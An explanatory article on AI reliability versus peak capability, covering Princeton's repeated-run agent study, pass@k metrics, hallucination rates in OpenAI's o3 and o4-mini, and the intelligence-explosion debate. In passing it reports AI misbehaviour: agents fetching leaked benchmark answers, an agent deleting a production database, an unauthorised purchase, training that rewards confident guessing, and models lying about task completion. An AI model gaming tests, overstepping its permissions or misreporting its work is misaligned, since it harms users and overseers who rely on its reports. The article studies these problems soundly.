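# Reliability and hallucination in AI systems compared with their peak capability

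## What reliability means and how it enters the debate on fast AI progress

In AI research, reliability means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Researchers distinguish it from peak capability, the hardest thing a system can do at least some of the time. The distinction matters most for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database over several steps. Their peak capability has risen very fast, but researchers disagree about whether their reliability has kept pace. The disagreement matters because reliability affects how much work AI can take over and how quickly it could speed up its own development.

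Two events in the autumn of 2026 show how far an AI system's reliability can fall below its peak capability. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked it out with Claude, the language model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In late October The Washington Post had published Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), which tested six chatbots on the midterm elections. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed local politicians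 as candidates for federal office.

The comparison is uneven, and the two Claudes may have been different versions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how Alpöge, an expert, guided the model through months of repeated attempts. Lean would have rejected a wrong proof no matter how confidently it was worded. A voter in Wyoming gets one answer and can check it only by looking up the answer herself. Much of the disagreement over reliability is about which of these situations is more like the work people want AI to do.

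### The basic terms

Accuracy is the share of all questions or tasks that a system gets right. Most tests report it and little else. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that this one number hides what a user most needs to know. It does not separate an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. They take a fuller account from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture, and divide reliability into four parts:

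- Consistency: the system gets the same result when someone repeats the task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: performance holds up when a tool breaks down or a user words the same request differently.
- Predictability: the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: failures are rarely severe. US aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

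None of these requires great capability. A pocket calculator can do very little, but it is extremely reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper*, an essay on the same research, that consistency is not always desirable, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job.

Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which 30 answers are wrong. If another model also gets 70 right but states 99% confidence for those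 and 95% for the 30 wrong ones, its discrimination is perfect. A user who knew to reject answers below 99% confidence could discard every error, but one who took 95% at face value would accept them all. The Brier score, in the form that Rabanser and colleagues use, combines the two properties. It is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The model that always states 70% scores 0.79, and the overconfident one scores 0.73.

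A model can be calibrated even if it has little knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can decline to answer, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention. Because models can abstain, a question with a single right answer has three possible outcomes (right, wrong and abstained), and two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers.

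A hallucination is a plausible, confident statement that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposed to be based on. Researchers disagree on how to calculate a hallucination rate, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 10. Its wrong-answer share, which is wrong answers divided by all questions, is 30%. Some tests instead divide wrong answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 75%. On that second definition, a model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, although it gives wrong answers a third as often as the first model.

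Misstating a given source also differs from being wrong about the world. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. He and his co-author had run poetry workshops about environmental change and had not studied memory. Anyone with the paper at hand could have caught this error. Catching an error about the world requires an independent record of the truth, as when OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. A chatbot can also repeat a source accurately and still be wrong about the world, because the source itself is wrong. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the mistakes in the voter guides to websites with incorrect information,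 some of it apparently written with the help of AI.

### How one agent can score 99.8% and 16.8%

Two measures quantify the gap between peak capability and consistency. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Take an agent that succeeds in 70% of runs on every task, and assume the runs are independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so pass@5 is 99.8%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, so pass^5 is 16.8%. With ten attempts, the same agent's pass@10 exceeds 99.999% and its pass^10 falls to 2.8%.

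The right figure depends on whether there is a verifier, a procedure that tells good outputs from bad ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an expert. With a dependable verifier, a user can run the agent five times, discard the failures and keep one success, though this takes five times the computing. A mathematician can do this with Lean. If the agent issues refunds to five customers and nobody checks them, the relevant figure is pass^5, the chance that all five refunds are correct.

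These figures depend on the assumption that the agent has the same 70% chance of success on every task. An agent could also reach 70% accuracy by always solving seven tasks out of ten and never solving the other three. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would then both be 70%, because repeated attempts would not change the result. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with an outcome consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the agent with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.16. For unattended work, the agent with fixed failures is easier to use, because its manager can learn which three tasks not to give it.

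These distinctions begin to shrink at very high accuracy. Engineers measure progress at that level in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 90% to 99%. An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs has a pass^5 (the chance that five runs all succeed) of 95.1%, and one more nine raises it to 99.5%.

### The argument from unreliability to slower progress

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The proposed mechanism is a loop. Researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments and judge the results. Once AI systems can do most of this, the size of the research workforce depends on the supply of computers and no longer on the supply of trained people. That workforce builds a better system, which does the next round of research faster or better, and so on. The loop slows down wherever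 a person has to check the output, because checking goes at human speed. Sceptics who expect unreliability to act as such a brake reason roughly as follows:

1. The peak capability of AI systems rises fast.
2. Their reliability rises slowly.
3. Automation needs high reliability, and so does the automation of AI research.
4. Therefore automation and AI progress will accelerate less than peak scores suggest.

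Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, come closest to holding all of these views. In an essay with Rabanser, they draw on repeated runs of the same agents to argue that reliability lags capability, and that it will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers treat it as a goal separate from accuracy. They write that autonomous work where mistakes have serious consequences requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They set a lower requirement for tools whose output a person reviews. They suggest that the gap between reliability and capability may partly explain why AI has had no sudden effect on employment, and they count it among the barriers to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They write little about AI research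 itself, however, so their argument implies a slower intelligence explosion only if research resembles work in which errors have serious consequences and nobody is checking.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has warned about the limits of this technology since 2001, put the complaint more bluntly in *26 months of ridicule and failure*: "Reliability is still a dream." In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he looked back on 2025 and judged that agents had not become reliable either. He also suggested there that building ever larger models was bringing diminishing returns, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that peak capability is rising fast. AI results in mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence against him on diminishing returns, but they don't weaken his complaint about reliability.

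Andrej Karpathy reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from his five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. He described a "march of nines" in which each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. He also doubts an explosion for a reason that doesn't depend on the nines. He regards AI as a continuation of centuries of automation and expects it to spread gradually, leaving economic growth on its existing path. The 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that serious analysts of the AI boom treat unreliability as a minor nuisance when it is a deep limitation.

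Opponents can accept that today's systems are unreliable and still reject the conclusion. One reply is that reliability follows capability with a lag. A system often fails on tasks at the edge of its ability, and as it improves, those tasks become routine and people move on to harder ones. Users would then always see frequent failures on the hardest tasks they try, even if success on any fixed task was rising quickly. Rabanser and colleagues concede part of this. They write that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast in absolute terms, and that if accuracy gets high enough, what kind of failures remain may no longer matter. They leave open whether general methods, such as more computing at the time of use and more training by trial and error, will improve reliability along with everything else, or whether each part of reliability will need its own painstaking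 work. This is probably the main point of disagreement between the two camps.

Other critics dispute the premise that AI research needs high reliability. Researchers try many things and keep what works, so a failed experiment wastes little beyond time and computing, and pass@k may be the better guide to what AI can contribute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew this lesson from the Riemann proof. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything one can "definitely test", and that this includes making AI better at making AI. His argument depends on how much of AI research can be definitely tested. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a change makes a program run faster, but it takes far longer to find out whether a line of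 research deserved a year's computing budget, or whether a new model will behave well in conditions nobody tried. Some parts of AI research may therefore need high reliability while others do not.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Asking a model each question once gives good evidence of its accuracy, and the hardest problems it solves in any of several attempts show its peak capability. Neither measures consistency, which requires running the same task many times. To measure hallucination, researchers have to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. They can use these methods to test directly the premise that reliability rises slowly, but only on tasks that can be scored. Headline figures can also stay flat for years while every new model does better on any fixed set of questions, because error rates rise again when test-makers replace an easy test with a harder one.

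A mathematical proof can show that, under stated assumptions, a certain kind of system must make certain kinds of errors, or that it could avoid them by declining to answer. Such proofs do not show how fast error rates will fall in practice, and a system that avoided errors by refusing most questions would be of little use.

Statistical models of failure relate small errors to failure on long tasks. They use the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. They also use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Researchers can use these measures to estimate how far dependable performance lags behind occasional success, and so how long the lag might last. The accuracy of the estimate depends on assumptions about how the hazard rate changes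 during a task, particularly at success rates higher than anyone has measured.

How reliable automation needs to be depends on the consequences of its errors, and evidence on this comes mainly from engineering experience and records of deployed systems. An error matters more when it is hard to notice and hard to undo. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, in a study covered by NPR, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on such an answer could lose the chance to register. (Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.) Records of deployed systems are biased because organisations choose which tasks to hand over and many errors are never discovered. They also provide little evidence about AI research, where the users are experts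 and the outputs can often be tested. The laboratories would have to supply most of that evidence, on how much of their researchers' time goes into checking AI output and whether AI help makes their models improve any faster.

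## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Much of the evidence that reliability lags behind capability comes from one experiment at Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues had agents attempt the same tasks several times, reworded the instructions, broke the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models released between April 2024 and December 2025. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models and runs to mid-2026. Between the two versions, the team corrected a formula and blocked several ways agents could look up the answers. They still concluded that, over two years, the models had become far more capable but only slightly more reliable.

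### How the experiment worked

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which a general assistant searches the web, reads files, runs code and combines the results into one short answer. The grader accepts only an exact match, and people typically get more than 90% right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. Earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26. On all 50 tasks the agents looked less predictable, because a faulty answer key marks an agent wrong when it was confident and right.

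Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 955 ordinary runs per model. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero. Any remaining variation then comes from the computing itself, for example from how many other requests a server is handling at that moment. Users cannot change this setting on reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, so those models ran at their defaults. Reasoning models are more common among the newer releases, so comparing old models with new ones partly compares zero temperature with default temperature, which probably makes the newer models look less consistent than they would at the same setting. The scores still describe what users experience, because users of reasoning models get the default settings too.

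The team then altered the agents' prompts and tools. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote five paraphrases of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A question about the population of Paris, for example, might end with "latest census pls". In other runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing, or the tools returned the same data under different field names and in different date formats. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as a refund for the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

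The experiment yields twelve metrics, with four for consistency, two for safety and three for each of the other dimensions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, lists the scores of all 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. A score of 1 is the best possible on every metric.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55 to 0.87 |
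| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Share kept when data formats change | 0.82 to 1.00 |
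| Robustness | Prompt | Share kept when the user words the task differently | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success got higher confidence than a failure | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |
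| Safety | Harm | One minus the average severity of the violations | 0.39 to 0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and only the Brier score counts towards predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide the catastrophic damage an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

### Findings by dimension

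Consistency improved little. Every agent on the tracker scores lower for action order than for action mix, which means the agents choose similar kinds of action each time but arrange them differently. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable planning. The changes in order matter more to a company that has to audit what its agents do than to someone who only wants the answer. The cost of a task also varies between runs. A resource score of 0.70, near the bottom of the range, corresponds to a typical variation of about 36% around the average cost.

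Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team suggests that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. A simpler explanation is that a weak model fails the same hard tasks every time, which the metric counts as consistent. This fits the results on GAIA, where some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder. The team thinks this happened because those models failed the hardest tasks almost every time.

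Twelve of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more on robustness to tool faults, but the test was milder than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so a lasting fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of its calls. The authors say their disturbances cover a small part of what happens in real use, where a database's whole structure may change overnight.

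Rewording the task hurt performance more than breaking the tools. Most of the leading models handled the paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. The paper's explanation is that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent searching the open web can start down the wrong path and not recover. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote them, and the protocol removes stray formatting and very short variants, but a paraphrase that dropped a detail of the question could still count against the agent.

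Calibration improved the most. Early models often expressed high confidence on tasks they then failed. Recent models, especially Claude models, express confidence much closer to their actual success rate. Overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination, which a user needs to pick out the bad answers, shows no such progress on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse. It improved on τ-bench, though from a very low base. For most models, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence worked no better than discarding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds on 80.0% of runs but has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.50 is chance, so its confidence gives a user almost no help in finding the roughly one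 result in five that is wrong.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. These scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the authors list as a limitation. They also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three well-known failures, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. They make this argument in hindsight and did not test those three products.

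### The corrected formula and the leaked answers

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what most people mean by reliability, but the first version of the study calculated it wrongly. For a task with an observed success rate of p, the variance of the pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p). The first formula divided the sample variance, a slightly larger estimate used to infer the variance of a whole population, by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from one. With five runs, that ratio is 5/4 for any task with mixed results, so every such task scored −0.25, which the formula raised to 0. A task with four successes scored the same as one with two or three. Only unanimous tasks scored 1, so the average was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

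The final formula divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest value possible for a pass-or-fail task. If p is the success rate, the score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². For four successes in five runs, p is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Princeton credits four readers with spotting the mistake and attributes it to the choice of variance estimate. But changing only that estimate would have left every task with both successes and failures at exactly 0, so the smooth scale comes from the new denominator.

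| Successes in five runs | First formula | Final formula | Chance that two of the five runs, picked at random, both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using only five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but on some tasks four or all five runs will happen to have the same result, so it will score 0.20 on average. Five runs also give little information about very high reliability. An agent that succeeds on a task 95% of the time will succeed in all five runs in 77% of experiments and look perfectly reliable on that task.

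The second set of repairs concerned GAIA, where the team found that agents could reach the correct answers in two places. Each task's file also contained the answer, and although the agent received only part of the file, it had access to the folder where the whole file was stored. Copies of the answers were also online, and in many cases the agent went straight to a known copy. File names made this easier because they included the benchmark's name. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name and blocked the common websites that host copies.

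In the same audit, the team found faults that had made the tasks harder than intended. Agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the software for opening one was missing. Under either formula, a task that every run fails counts as perfectly consistent. The leaks inflated accuracy and the missing software lowered it, so the February and final scores come from different tests as well as different formulas.

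### The models of 2026

The final version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. According to Princeton, reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives separate results for the two benchmarks. On one, apparently GAIA, the model scored 62.8% for accuracy, 0.61 for consistency and 0.79 for overall reliability. On the other, it scored 79.5% for accuracy, 0.84 for consistency and 0.89 for reliability. Robustness was similar on both (0.95 and 0.97), so most of the difference in reliability comes from consistency. A company that tested this model only on airline customer service would overestimate its performance on open-ended research.

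Small differences between models mean little. τ-bench has 26 tasks, so a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The study also used only one scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it) per benchmark, and a better one might change the results. The authors plan to test commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent

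Under the final formula, an agent's outcome consistency can fall as the agent improves. An agent that fails every run of every task has a consistency of 1. If a new version succeeds half the time on every task, its consistency falls to 0. The score starts to recover only when the success rate rises above 50%, and it returns to 1 when the agent never fails. In contrast, pass^5, the chance that five runs all succeed, rises throughout, from 0 for the first version to 3.1% for the second and 100% for a perfect one.

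Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of capability, which is reasonable because an agent's owner can plan around failures that always occur in the same place. But the argument that unreliability will slow automation concerns work that agents could take over, and an agent that consistently fails at a task cannot take it over. The tracker's least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency and GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, yet few employers would prefer the first agent, because it succeeds in 16.7% of runs and GPT-5.5 succeeds in 71.1%.

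The published averages are enough to work out pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. For a task run five times, the chance that two different runs both succeeded is p − (5/4)p(1 − p). Since 4p(1 − p) is one minus the consistency score, averaging over tasks gives

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency).

This gives about 10% for the least accurate agent and about 75% for the most accurate one. The same figures show that after the least accurate agent has succeeded at a task once, a second run fails about 37% of the time. That rate is about 6% for the most accurate agent and about 13% for GPT-5.5.

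This is a large improvement, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability has barely moved. From the weakest agent to the most accurate, the overall failure rate falls about fourfold, from 83% to 20%, and the rate at which successes fail to repeat falls about sixfold. This compares models rather than dates, and it relies on rounded averages over two benchmarks. (pass^5 would be a stricter test, but it can't be calculated from two averages per agent.) Still, the finding that consistency has stagnated depends heavily on scoring repeated failure the same as repeated success. The agents are not ready for unattended work where errors are serious. The Princeton group considers 99.9% reliability necessary for such work, and a 6% chance that a successful task will fail when repeated is far from that standard.

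### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, which is surprisingly high for two properties that are supposed to be separate. Accuracy and outcome consistency have a correlation of only 0.43, so the close relationship must come mainly from other components of reliability.

On the tracker's figures, the Brier score accounts for about three quarters of the increase in overall reliability that goes with higher accuracy. This score can improve even when an agent's stated confidence doesn't change. If an agent claims 90% confidence on every task, its score improves from 0.35 to 0.83 when its success rate rises from 20% to 80%. Real models did become better calibrated, but some of their apparent gain in predictability arose because success rates rose to meet confidence that was already high.

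Rabanser and colleagues base their claim on how slowly reliability improves as accuracy rises, which is compatible with a high correlation between the two. Ten more percentage points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more on the reliability score. Whether that is slow depends on the units. Accuracy on the tracker runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability runs from 0.69 to 0.87, so even an agent that fails five times out of six scores at least 0.69 out of 1. Its score is that high largely because robustness is a ratio (an agent that succeeds rarely can succeed just as rarely when its tools fail) and because repeated failure counts as consistency. This leaves good agents little room to score higher, so a flat line could hide large practical gains.

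Engineers avoid this problem by defining reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. The paper gives several reasons for not using that definition. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody knows in advance which tasks users will give it, and the websites and software around it keep changing. The paper presents its metrics as a working substitute until the field can agree on these things. That seems fair, but it means that the overall score is not a probability, so a manager cannot use it to calculate how many refunds will go wrong next month. The individual metrics are more useful. The finding of weak discrimination holds despite all of these objections, because an agent gets no credit on that metric for being accurate or for failing consistently.

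### Random and systematic failures

Repeated runs can also separate systematic failures, which happen on every run, from random ones, which happen only on some. Retrying with a verifier helps only with random failures, so systematic ones require a better model or a different approach.

The tracker's averages give a rough measure of how many failures are random. When the least accurate agent fails a run, another attempt at the same task succeeds only about 8% of the time. For the two next weakest agents, the figure is about 13%. For the six agents that Princeton ranks as most reliable overall, it is between 19% and 31%, with GPT-5.5 at the top of that range. A larger share of failures is therefore random in better agents, although most failures of even the strongest agents still recur on a second attempt. This pattern fits the complaint that an agent fails at something it managed a moment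 ago, and it may explain why unreliability becomes more noticeable as models improve.

Repeated runs before and after a model upgrade could show whether the upgrade fixes intermittent or consistent failures, but luck would make the new model look better than it is. Suppose researchers select the tasks that the old model passed on some of five runs and failed on others, and count a task as fixed if the new model passes all five. A task with a true success rate of 80% on both models would look fixed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Luck would matter much less for tasks that the old model failed on all five runs. To correct for it, the researchers could run the old model another five times, count how many intermittent failures disappear without an upgrade, and credit the new model only with fixes beyond that number.

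## The higher hallucination rates of 2025 reasoning models

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that they could do more on their own than other public models. But on one of OpenAI's tests, o3 gave twice as many false answers about people as o1, an earlier reasoning model, and o4-mini gave three times as many. Reliability seemed to be falling as peak capability rose, and researchers soon asked whether training a model to reason makes it less truthful.

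### OpenAI's table

OpenAI (2025) published the results in a system card, the safety report released with a new model. One of the two tests, PersonQA, consists of questions about people, with answers checked against publicly available facts. The other, SimpleQA, has about 4,000 short questions on many subjects, each with a single indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, say they selected questions that were hard for GPT-4, so error rates on SimpleQA are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

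The card gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model but doesn't state the denominators. The last two columns below assume that both rates are shares of all questions, which makes the hallucination rate the share of wrong answers. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100% for every model, and o1's rates on PersonQA add up to only 63%.

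| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Left unanswered | Right answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

If the hallucination rate is instead a share of attempted answers, the last column for PersonQA becomes 84% for o1 and 67% for o3, so o3 looks less precise either way.

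OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The PersonQA results support this. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A model that answers questions its predecessor left unanswered is likely to lose some precision, because those questions tend to be the hardest. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, o1 has the higher net score, 31 points to 26. o3 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

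That explanation works less well for o4-mini, which got fewer questions right than o1 even though it attempted 84 out of 100, compared with 63 for o1. OpenAI pointed out that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more, but a model that knows less can also abstain more. Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates* gives a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8% for o3-mini, an older reasoning model that is also small. Neither small size nor reasoning training is enough to explain o4-mini's 48%, and OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the results.

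### How rewarding only the final answer can favour a lucky guess

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, the usual score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A developer might also use this rule for a factual question that the model is unsure about, such as the year a small railway station opened.

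1. The model makes eight attempts. In five it admits that it doesn't know, and in three it names a year. One of the three years happens to be right.
2. The lucky guess scores 1. The two wrong years and the five admissions all score 0.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average of 0.125. The lucky guess is 0.875 above the average, and the other seven attempts are 0.125 below it.
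4. The algorithm makes the lucky guess more likely and the other seven attempts less likely. It discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong year.
5. Over thousands of such questions the model learns to name a year. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while abstaining always earns 0.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive to guess. If a wrong year lost the model one point, guessing would raise its expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right.

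The reward can also reinforce bad reasoning, because many algorithms give every word of an attempt the same credit, so a false sentence is reinforced if the final answer is right. Li and Ng (2025) analyse this kind of training mathematically in *The Hallucination Dilemma* and find three further problems. When right answers are rare, most attempts produce no signal and a few produce a very large one, which makes training unstable. If 1% of attempts are right, for example, the signal's typical fluctuation is about ten times its average. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and many of the answers it tries are false. Finally, if the model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm leaves the model unchanged. These results show how hallucination can arise under a simplified reward, but not how often it does in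 a commercial model.

If training rewards guessing, a model should abstain less and give more right answers and more wrong ones, as happened between o1 and o3. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and o1 still left 37% of PersonQA questions unanswered. The system card does not describe how OpenAI rewarded either model, so outsiders cannot tell what changed. OpenAI later gave the guessing explanation some support in *Introducing GPT-5*, where it wrote that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident about an uncertain answer, because doing so earns reward in training.

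### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

Three research groups compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, and all three tested DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1. Li and Ng concluded that reasoning training increases hallucination. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, concluded that the effect depends on the kind of training and that R1 was better than V3. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that R1 was worse than V3 at long answers. Higher scores are better on every test below.

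| Study | Test | What the score counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | SimpleQA | Right answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| Yao and colleagues | TriviaQA | Right answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Li and Ng | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| Li and Ng | HalluQA (in Chinese) | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| Li and Ng | HaluEval | Right choices between two given answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
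| Chen and colleagues | Six long-form tests | Claims that a web search supports | 55.0% | 44.7% |

Since the models are the same, much of the disagreement must come from the tests. Yao and colleagues count only right answers, so their measure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. By that measure, o3 would hallucinate less than o1 on PersonQA, because it got 59% right and o1 got 47%. In a long answer, a model can make any number of claims, and each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, resembled o3 in this respect. In the long-form tests, it stated more correct facts per answer than its ordinary counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), but a smaller share of its claims was supported (38.3% against 51.4%). R1 did worse on both measures.

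Some of the scores probably reflect failures other than hallucination. Random guessing on HaluEval would be right half the time, but one small reasoning model in Li and Ng's study scored 11.6%, most likely because many of its responses never reached a valid choice.

Yao and colleagues grouped models by training method. Four had first learned to imitate worked examples of reasoning and then gone through reinforcement learning. All four became more accurate, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on SimpleQA and by 2.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA. Three models had only the reinforcement learning, and their accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 5.6 to 29.9 points. Five had only the imitation stage, which is called distillation when the examples come from a stronger model. Each model's average accuracy over the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

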